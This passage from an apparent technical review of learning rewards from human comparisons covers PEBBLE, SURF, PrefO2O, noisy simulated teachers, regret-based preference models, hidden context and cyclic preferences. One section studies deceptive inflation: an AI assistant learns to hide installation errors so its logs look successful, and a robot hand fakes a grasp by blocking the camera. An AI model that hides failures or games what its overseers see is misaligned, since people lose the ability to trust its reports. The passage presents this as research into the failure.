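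Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tried a simpler rule and asked about the pairs for which the reward model's prediction was closest to 50%. This rule uses only the first term of the information-gain formula, so it can't distinguish a pair the model has learned nothing about from one whose two members are equally good. It still beat random choice on a four-legged robot, but on two simpler robots neither this rule nor choosing by disagreement helped. They also tried choosing pairs to cover as wide a range of behaviour as possible, but this took longer than random choice and gave no better results.

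### Getting more from the agent's experience

PEBBLE's main savings came from changes to how the agent trains. So that the first comparisons show more than an untrained robot's twitching, PEBBLE lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this time the reward for a state $s$ is

$$r(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among all those the agent has visited. A state at a distance of 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69, and one at a distance of 0.1 earns −2.30. A robot that keeps lying on the floor soon earns very little for it, so it tries other movements, and the first clips the person sees are much more varied.

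The second change is that PEBBLE keeps all of the agent's old experience, which the 2017 system mostly discarded, and recalculates every reward after each update to the reward model, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done for Atari games. The agent then needs far less practice to learn a task, so it has less time to develop behaviour that needs new labels.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match the corresponding agent trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. On the four-legged robot, recalculating rewards improved performance substantially, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also improved the 2017 method on two of the three tasks, so its benefit does not depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

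The researchers also gave feedback themselves. They taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, where the 2017 system had used 900, and taught a four-legged robot to wave one leg with 200. They judged both behaviors by watching, so the figures of 50 and 900 are only roughly comparable. The result for a two-legged walker was more telling. The standard benchmark's hand-written reward had taught it to walk on one leg while earning the maximum score, but after 200 comparisons it walked on both legs.

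### Labels that nobody gave

An agent produces far more clips than a person can judge. SURF, an extension of PEBBLE that Jongjin Park and colleagues published in 2022, also trains the reward model on pairs that nobody has compared. If the model assigns a very high probability to a person preferring one clip over the other, SURF treats that prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if it were a person's answer.

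Because the model already predicts the pseudo-labels with near certainty, each one changes its rewards very little. Pseudo-labels can help the model apply what it has learned more consistently, but they cannot correct a wrong prediction made with high confidence, and training on them increases that confidence.

SURF also makes more training pairs from each human label by cropping. It cuts a shorter clip from each of the two that a person compared and gives the new pair the same label. Two 60-step clips, for instance, each contain 11 different 50-step clips, which makes 121 possible pairs. Most of these labels will be right if one robot walks well throughout and the other stumbles throughout. But if the person's choice depended on a landing in the last five steps, many of the cropped pairs will have the wrong label.

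### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration contains much more information than a comparison, but it may be a poor example of what the person wants. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to find roughly the right reward function and comparisons to refine it. If $\Phi(\xi)$ contains the feature totals of a demonstration $\xi$, then the probability of a set of weights $w$ after seeing it is

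$$P(w\mid \xi)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi)\big)$$

where $\beta$ measures how skilled the demonstrator is. Suppose someone drives cautiously, with totals of 3 for speed and 8 for distance from other cars. With $\beta=1$, weights that reward only distance become $e^{5}\approx148$ times as probable as weights that reward only speed. The comparisons then start from this estimate instead of treating all weights as equally likely.

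In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, three were worse than one, which the researchers attributed to lower-quality demonstrations on a harder task. In the formula, three demonstrations like the cautious one would raise the ratio from 148 to over 3 million. If all three were clumsy in the same way, the program would therefore give almost all the probability to the wrong weights and need many comparisons to correct them.

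Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a physical robot arm with five demonstrations, and also with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants thought the arm did the task better with the second method and preferred to train it that way. They did not find it easier, partly because each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate. Palan and colleagues also found that people could usefully rank several trajectories instead of picking the best. In simulation, the program learned as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a choice of the best of five.

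### Borrowing answers from other tasks

People want some of the same things from a robot whether it is closing a drawer or pressing a button, such as a direct approach and no wasted movement. A reward model might therefore need to learn these preferences only once. Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method (2023) trains a reward model on many tasks so that a small amount of further training adapts it to a new one. But according to *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the method needs thousands of labels for each of about ten earlier tasks, then hundreds or thousands more for the new one. It therefore saves labels only for someone who plans to teach a robot a great many tasks.

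PrefO2O needs 100 human labels on each of a few earlier tasks and none on the new one. In its first stage, which is offline, a neural network summarises each clip as a list of numbers. For every pair that people compared, the program subtracts one clip's list from the other's. Training mixes these differences across tasks but separates them by which clip people preferred. The program also trains a reward model on the same summaries.

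On the new task, the agent starts from that reward model and trains with PEBBLE, but no person answers the questions. Instead, the program matches each new pair of clips to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks and takes a weighted vote of their labels. If the matches have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and people preferred the first clip in only the first two, the new label is "first clip" with a confidence of 0.9. The program then reduces the label's weight if the new pair looks unlike anything in the earlier tasks.

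In simulation, this method worked about as well as training on the true reward, and sometimes better. When the earlier tasks involved a different robot, results fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, the trained policies stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches the robots' raw movements, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at stacking and 1 of 10 at moving the object.

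The PrefO2O experiments show that borrowed answers can replace synthetic labels on these tasks, but not how the result compares with asking people. Wang and colleagues write that PrefO2O matches or exceeds methods trained with real human feedback, but the strong comparison-based method they tested it against used synthetic labels. The only competitor with human labels on the new task was the few-shot method, which had 100 of them and far less earlier data than it was designed for.

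The preferences that carried over were ones a robot could learn from almost any task that involves picking things up. The researchers found that progress towards the object was most strongly linked to a clip being preferred, followed by the directness of the path and then smoothness. If a new task depends on something that none of the earlier ones involved, such as not spilling a drink, the robot can't learn that preference from them, as the researchers acknowledge.

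### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Most of the label counts above come from programs that read the true reward and never make a mistake. B-Pref, the set of tests by Lee and colleagues, includes teachers with more human failings. Each differs from the perfect teacher in one way:

- The *stochastic* teacher chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it often picks the worse clip when two are close.
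- The *mistake* teacher reverses 10% of its answers at random.
- The *skip* teacher refuses to answer when neither clip has enough reward.
- The *equal* teacher declares a tie when the difference is small.
- The *myopic* teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one after it, so in a 50-step clip the last 10 steps have 65% of the total weight.

*RIME* (2024), a later paper on noisy comparisons, uses several of the same teachers and describes how the equal teacher's threshold changes during training. This teacher declares a tie if the two clips' rewards differ by less than 10% of the current policy's average reward for a clip of that length. A difference large enough to decide a comparison early in training can therefore count as a tie later.

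PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method both did fairly well with teachers that were perfect, skipped questions or declared ties, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that stops a model from fitting its labels too confidently, did not help. A method that needs 1,400 perfect labels may therefore need many more from people, or may not reach the same performance.

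On the four-legged robot, agents learned better from the imperfect teachers that skipped questions or declared ties than from the perfect one. The perfect teacher names a winner even if one clip earns 10.00 and the other 10.01, so the reward model is trained to treat a trivial difference as a real preference. Letting people answer "about equal" is an easy improvement.

B-Pref's simulated teachers are still crude. The mistake teacher is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one, whereas people mostly make mistakes on close ones. The stochastic teacher would make far fewer mistakes if a benchmark's designers simply multiplied every reward by ten. B-Pref is useful for finding methods that break easily, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how many human labels a method needs.

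### Letting a model answer

Another approach is to have an AI model compare the clips. In RL-VLM-F, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compares images of the robot's behaviour and chooses the better one. This replaces the human labeller entirely, leaving only the cost of computing. Wang and colleagues warn that such labels can be inconsistent and can differ from what people intend.

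They tested RL-VLM-F with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and its labels were clearly less accurate than PrefO2O's. They suggest that the model judged whether a movement looked plausible and missed distinctions that mattered for the task. They also report that the accuracy of its labels collapsed when the earlier tasks used a different robot, which is hard to explain because RL-VLM-F doesn't use the earlier tasks. The size of the gap should therefore be treated with caution, and newer models may well do better.

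A more basic problem is what "accurate" means. Wang and colleagues counted a label as correct if it agreed with the benchmark's own reward function, which is common practice. One of their tasks was walking with the same simulated walker that had earned a perfect score on one leg. A model could therefore agree fully with that reward only by rating one-legged walking highly, even though most people would not. Agreement with a benchmark's reward is a reasonable measure of whether a labelling method works as intended, but finding out whether the method could replace people requires comparing its labels with theirs.

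### Fewer labels and less checking

Human labels are also used to test the reward model. Holding back 37% of 5,000 labels, as the 2017 system did, leaves about 1,850 for testing. If the model predicts 80% of them correctly, its true accuracy is probably within 2 percentage points of that. Holding back the same share of the 50 labels used to train PEBBLE's backflip would leave only 18, and the margin would be about 18 points. A reward model that scored 80% could then have a true accuracy of about 62%, when guessing would give 50%.

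Carefully choosing which pairs people label also makes those labels a less representative test of the reward model. If people label only pairs the model is uncertain about, its accuracy on them will understate its accuracy on ordinary pairs. The test will also miss pairs on which the model is confident and wrong, because people never label them. Pseudo-labels can't fix this, because they come from the model being tested.

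Labeling also leads people to watch the agent. In 2017, the Pong agents that played endless rallies were those whose labels all came from the start of training. A method that needs no labels for the new task requires even less watching, since nobody has to look at the robot until it has finished learning. Wang and colleagues could tell that their agents had succeeded because simulated benchmarks have a true reward, but someone with a new task has no such score.

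Watching the finished robot in the training environment may not reveal flaws in the learned reward. Palan and colleagues moved the obstacle before asking people to judge their robot arm. Many of the arms trained only on demonstrations then did not even try to reach the goal. In several cases the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding collisions, which had caused no trouble while the obstacle was further away.

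Such checks take little time compared with what these methods save. At four seconds each, 200 comparisons of randomly chosen clips from the finished policy take 13 minutes and measure the reward model's accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. Checks that need an expert are more expensive, but unnoticed mistakes in those tasks also do more harm.

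## What people's comparisons reveal about what they want

A reward model can predict people's answers well and still be wrong about what they meant, because turning an answer into a reward requires an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that people compare the two clips by their total reward.

### What a person compares

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenged this assumption with an example in which a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other, two steps towards it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but most people would surely choose the clip in which the vehicle is heading for the goal.

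Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare *regret* instead, meaning how much a clip's actions fall short of the best possible ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under an optimal policy, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the Q-value of action $a$ in that state under the same policy. The difference, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, is the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ adds up these losses:

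$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The probability of preferring $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ has the same logistic form as before, with regret in place of partial return:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

If every action has a predictable result, most of the terms cancel and the regret of an $n$-step segment becomes

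$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

Suppose the vehicle starts both clips five steps from the goal, so that $V^*(s_0)=-5$. In the first clip it moves two steps away, so it has lost 2 points and has seven steps to go, for a total of −9 and a regret of 4. In the second clip it moves two steps towards the goal, so it has lost 2 points and has three steps to go, for a total of −5 and a regret of 0. The regret model predicts that people will choose the second clip with probability 0.98.

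Partial return does not account for where a clip begins and ends. A car speeding towards a brick wall has a higher partial return than a car that escapes a crash with a scrape, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far. Partial return also rewards luck, favouring a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket, whereas regret counts the purchase as a mistake whatever the result. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, provided actions have predictable results. They can differ greatly on the one- or two-second clips that people usually see.

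### What unlimited answers would determine

Knox and colleagues proved that if people answer by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments are enough to find the optimal policies. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a segment contains only optimal actions, so these segments tie for first place in people's ranking. Any reward function that reproduces all the answers must put the same segments first, so it makes the same actions optimal. The proof holds even if people never make a mistake.

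Partial return offers no such guarantee. For example, an agent might be able to end a task with either a shortcut of one step that loses 10 points or a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps loses 4 points, for a total of 8, but worse if each loses 6, for a total of 12. If the clips people see are one step long, someone who compares partial returns without error will prefer a detour step to the shortcut in both cases, so the answers can't be used to tell which route is better. Someone who compares regret will prefer the detour's first step when each detour step loses 4 points, and the shortcut when each loses 6.

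Noisy answers would help here because they show how strong a preference is. They would not determine the constant that partial return leaves unknown when attempts vary in length, and with one-step clips they would not reveal the discount factor.

### A test with a delivery van

The theorem matters only if people do answer by regret. To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people on Mechanical Turk to drive a van around a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Each coin added 1 dollar and each roadblock subtracted 1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

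They used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model predicted people's answers. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses correspond to giving the actual answers a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return but still left most of the variation in them unexplained. When pairs had the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more.

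The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the partial return model; without them, that model did worse than random driving.

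This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip. But the participants knew the exact value of everything on the map and could fairly easily see where a route led on such a small grid. The regret model is also harder to use, because every change to the learned reward changes the optimal policy, and with it the regret of every clip. To avoid recalculating everything, Knox and colleagues worked out in advance what a set of policies would encounter, then used the best of them to estimate optimal behaviour.

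### Which future people imagine

The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most positions, so participants must sometimes have broken this assumption. The model also assumes that people care more about good decisions than lucky results. The study could not test this because the van always went where the driver sent it.

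A person may also doubt that the robot will behave optimally after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. If a person prefers the cliff road because they assume the car will drive perfectly, a car that learns from this preference but never learns to steer precisely may go over the edge.

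One model of preferences replaces the optimal advantage $A^*$ with the advantage under the policy that the labeller believes the agent will follow. In a human study, changing what participants believed about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, agents usually did best when the labeller's beliefs were close to what the agent could achieve after training. Telling labellers how capable the trained agent is likely to be may therefore help, although nobody knows this exactly before training.

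Other proposals include the future but assume less about it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the return the person expects after the clip to the partial return, and shows that an agent can still infer the person's goals if those expectations are wrong. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that the person understands how the policy in the clips behaves, which they can learn by watching it. The evidence that people consider what happens after a clip is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of what they imagine.

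### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the usual method works so well even if people don't compare partial returns. The partial-return and regret models both add up a number for each step and compare the totals. So if people answer by regret, a network trained in the usual way learns the optimal advantage $A^*$, and the program then uses $A^*$ as a reward.

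Treating a perfectly learned advantage as a reward does no harm. In every state the best action earns 0 and all others earn less, so the highest possible return is 0, and an agent gets it only by acting optimally throughout. In the vehicle example, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2. The advantage is the original reward after potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, and it is easier to learn from because each reward already reflects the long-term consequences of the action.

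A real network makes errors, and small ones can matter a lot. If the network gives 0.1 instead of 0 for driving up a road and again for driving back, the van can earn reward forever by going back and forth and never make the delivery. If every such loop has a negative total, the van will try to end the task. In 1,080 runs, Knox and colleagues compared training an agent with the learned function as its reward to using the function directly, by always taking the action with the highest value. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of them.

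Extending the training clips past the end of the task, with steps where nothing happens, pushed the highest value in each state closer to zero. Using the function directly avoids the problem and needs no reinforcement learning. Contrastive preference learning develops this idea. But an advantage function depends on the environment. If someone blocks a road, a step that used to lead towards the goal may now lead to a dead end, while the true reward stays the same. This may partly explain why McKinney and colleagues found that learned rewards often failed to train new agents.

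The same argument applies to chatbots. Developers usually treat each response as a one-step task, ignoring its effect on the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify under the partial return model. But if people's comparisons already take the rest of the conversation into account, it is right to pick the response with the highest learned value.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can try to get people to answer the way a model assumes, instead of finding a model that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued.

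In one experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these numbers. In a third, they changed only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and asked others either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage them to judge by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage them to judge by regret. A further version added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. In that version, the researchers also tried to encourage people to judge a path by its rewards plus the change in the van's prospects, including changes due to luck. The table compares the results with those of each control group.

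| Method | Target | Did answers move towards the target? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | Regret | No | Yes |
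| Change the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, random tunnels | Rewards plus change in prospects | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, random tunnels | Regret | No clear change | Mixed |

Showing people the numbers had a clear effect, but doing so requires knowing the true reward, so nobody could use it in practice. The other experiments had only 9 or 10 people in each group, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. Calculating regret also seems to be tiring. People who learned to do it and then had to learn a new task reported more trouble concentrating, and their answers were no closer to the regret model than the control group's.

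Rewording the question takes little effort and is worth trying, but new wording needs testing first. In the tunnel experiment, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved answers towards regret, which it was not meant to do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking more than one kind of question. Answers about outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing, but a separate question about decisions would be needed to show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

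### People who want different things

The discussion so far has assumed that one person with one set of values answers all the questions. In practice, researchers usually combine answers from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input. Besides the rater's identity, this can include the instructions they followed or their mood.

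One example is a chatbot that advises school students about applying to college in the United States. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, and the other 20% value it at 10. The average value is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, so including the information does more good than harm. But 80% of the answers are against it, so the reward model gives including it a lower reward than leaving it out.

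More data would not help. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average value would be −0.4, but everyone would give the same answers as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context. Recovering the order is possible in some cases, such as when people differ only by random noise that is the same for every option.

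They also prove that if people compare random pairs of options, the Bradley–Terry model instead ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three clips A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other clips, but the reward model ranks B first. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%.

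Without clip C, A would have come first, so the choice of clips to include can decide which behaviour gets the highest reward. Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores instead of one. In one version the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

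$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A large $s$ suggests that something hidden affects people's answers about that option. The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses in which half of the labels said which response was more helpful and the other half said which was less harmful. The share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and only 0.53 for the mixture. The method had detected the conflict without knowing which labels were which.

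They then judged each response cautiously, by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. A response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −1.7, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2, so the second ranks higher. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A second version of the method, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, did so 13% of the time when used cautiously, and was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness.

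Caution is right when people disagree about harm, but it would make the chatbot's answer worse in the grant example. Users disagree about whether the information is useful, and the low end of its range reflects those who find it a nuisance, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out. The method detects the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide how the chatbot should handle it.

If the developer can record who is answering, better modelling solves much of the problem. A reward model that takes a student's income as input can recommend the grant to those who need it. If one behaviour has to serve everyone, the developer needs to know how much each person cares, which means asking for something other than comparisons, such as ratings. Even then, someone has to decide whether one person's rating of 10 should count as much as another's.

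### Answers without a preference behind them

Disagreement can also arise because people have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research. When researchers asked people the same political questions months apart, many gave answers that looked random, probably because they wanted to be cooperative or didn't want to seem ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot that depends on the wording or order of the questions.

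Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets of people's judgements about AI responses. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the inconsistency wasn't just random noise, which should mostly have averaged out. But the result doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right, because if people with a particular background or view are more often inconsistent, removing them also removes their views.

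The researchers recommend repeating some questions later, rewording others and randomising the order. These checks can't detect people who consistently answer a different question from the one intended. Two annotators may each be consistent even though one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Fixing this requires a clearer question. The problem is probably smaller for robots, since most people can see which backflip is better. But someone watching two clips of a robot twitching on the floor may have no preference, and if the form requires a choice, their answer will be recorded as a preference anyway.

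### Behaviour that only looks good

People can also have clear preferences but misjudge what happened. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand only appeared to be grasping an object because it had moved between the object and the camera. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an agent learns from comparisons when people see only part of what it does.

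Let $G(\tau)$ be the true return of a trajectory, and let $O(\tau)$ be what the person sees of it. The person forms a belief $B$ about which trajectories could have produced that view, and judges the average return of those trajectories:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big]$$

With enough comparisons, the usual method learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, so the agent learns to do what looks best.

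In one example, an AI assistant installs software and a person reads the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log means that the assistant either never tried or failed and hid the error. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. The table shows each strategy's average return and how good that strategy looks to two people. The trusting person thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, and the suspicious person thinks the chance is 90%.

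| Strategy | True return | As the trusting person sees it | As the suspicious person sees it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

The trusting person's answers train the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant scores better by making people overestimate it. Suspicion solves the problem here but can cause another. Some programs print nothing when they install successfully, so a suspicious person may think the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read, which the researchers call *overjustification*. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the person, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults.

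Better modelling can help if the researcher knows what people believe when they see a given log. Lang and colleagues included these beliefs in the reward model's training and tested this on four small cases in which the usual method had chosen a poor policy. The new method found the best policy in three, although they attributed one of those results to luck. It failed in the fourth, where a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had used the hiding command, so people's answers depended only on the average reward of the two kinds of success. A reward function that strongly favours success with hidden errors fits every answer, and an assistant trained on it will hide errors.

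People have to see more of what happened to rule out such a reward function. Checking the full record takes a lot of work, but a researcher could do it for some comparisons and use the ordinary log for the rest. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people ask the agent what happened. This would work only if the agent's answers were reliable, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

### Preferences that go round in circles

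Every method so far gives each piece of behaviour a score, and scores can't represent a cycle. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, this makes the mathematics easier but may not match people's real preferences. Suppose a household robot can clear the table quickly, quietly or carefully, and three people live in the house:

- Ana prefers quick to quiet, and quiet to careful.
- Ben prefers quiet to careful, and careful to quick.
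- Cleo prefers careful to quick, and quick to quiet.

Each person's answers are consistent. But when the program pools them, quick beats quiet, quiet beats careful, and careful beats quick, each two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these results means a score difference of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The differences add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but for any set of scores they must add up to zero. The reward model fits these results best by giving all three the same reward, which is also what it would do if nobody cared how the robot cleared the table.

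A more powerful reward model would not help. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the avoidable part of a reward model's loss comes from information its features leave out and from whatever conflict between the answers those features reveal. If the reward model can't tell quick from careful, the two count as one option that beats quiet exactly half the time, and the cycle is hidden. Adding a feature that separates them reduces the loss from missing information but exposes the cycle.

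In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot responses, Dong and colleagues found that as they used more features, the loss from missing information fell and the loss from conflict rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Adding features can't make the best possible fit worse, because the reward model can give them no weight. The rise in total loss therefore probably came from imperfect fitting and isn't a reason to prefer crude features. Even with excellent features, a reward model can predict some answers badly because no set of scores fits them.

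The alternative is to give up scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a model that takes two options at once and predicts the probability $P(y\succ y')$ that people prefer one to the other, so it can represent cycles. It then treats the problem as a game between two policies, each of which tries to produce behaviour that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

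$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

For the household robot, the solution is to choose each way of clearing the table a third of the time. Against a robot that is always quick, the household robot wins half the time when it is quick, a third of the time when it is quiet and two-thirds of the time when it is careful, which averages to half. A robot that was always quick would lose to an always careful one two-thirds of the time.

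Self-play, in which the policy learns to beat its current self, can fail to find such a policy when preferences form a cycle, because training can move from quick to careful to quiet and back to quick forever. The 2023 method, Nash-MD, therefore trains the policy against a mixture of its current self and the policy it started from. The researchers proved that, in the simple case where the policy is a table of probabilities, this reaches the equilibrium of a version of the game that penalises moving away from the starting policy. They also tested neural-network versions on summarising text.

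*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses self-play for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. It finds that plain self-play can be unstable, and stabilises it by solving a series of easier games, each of which keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. Both methods were designed for language models, where a whole response counts as one choice. A robot makes many choices in a row, so comparing policies means comparing whole trajectories, and the program can no longer score single steps to show the agent which ones to change.

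For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the equilibrium gives each person their favourite a third of the time. This is one possible rule, and it seems fair. If the robot knows who is at home, it can learn a separate reward function for each of them, and none of those contains a cycle. When all three are at home, they might prefer to take turns, or to let whoever is trying to sleep decide. The robot could not learn which of these rules to follow from more comparisons of table-clearing.

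## Learning from a fixed dataset: reward model first, then offline reinforcement learning

Most of the methods described so far let the agent practise while people answer questions. On a physical robot, practice is slow, and a half-trained policy can damage the robot or hurt someone. Comparisons also require more trial runs, because the robot has to perform both behaviours. A simulator removes the danger, but someone has to build one that is accurate enough, and a policy that works in it may still fail on the real robot. Many robots already have logs of past work. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) proposed having people compare clips from such a log, then training the agent on the same log without letting it act.

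### Why unrecorded actions cause trouble

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the Q-value of each action and shift the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. A log contains results only for the actions taken, so the network has to estimate the Q-values of all other actions without data on their results. Suppose that in one state the recorded action is worth 5 and ten unrecorded actions are worth 3 each. If the network's estimates for those ten have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will be about 6 on average. The agent then picks an action that is worse than the recorded one, and the inflated value also raises its estimates for earlier states. An online agent would try the action, get a low reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action.

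Offline algorithms therefore limit how far the policy can move away from the log. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of actions that the log doesn't contain. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions similar to recorded ones. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out well:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a}-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

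$D$ is the logged dataset, $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour good outcomes. With $\beta=1$, an action with a return 2 above average gets a weight of 7.4, and one with a return 2 below average gets 0.14.

These limits also partly protect the agent from errors in the reward model. In the 2017 and 2018 experiments, agents with frozen reward models failed when they reached behaviour that nobody had labelled. An offline agent stays close to recorded behaviour, so it has fewer chances to exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model can still be wrong about recorded behaviour that nobody compared, which makes up most of the dataset.

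### Teaching a new task from old recordings

Shin and colleagues' method later took the name OPRL, for offline preference-based reward learning. It has four steps:

1. The program draws random pairs of segments from the log and picks the pair on which its seven reward models disagree most, much as the 2017 system did.
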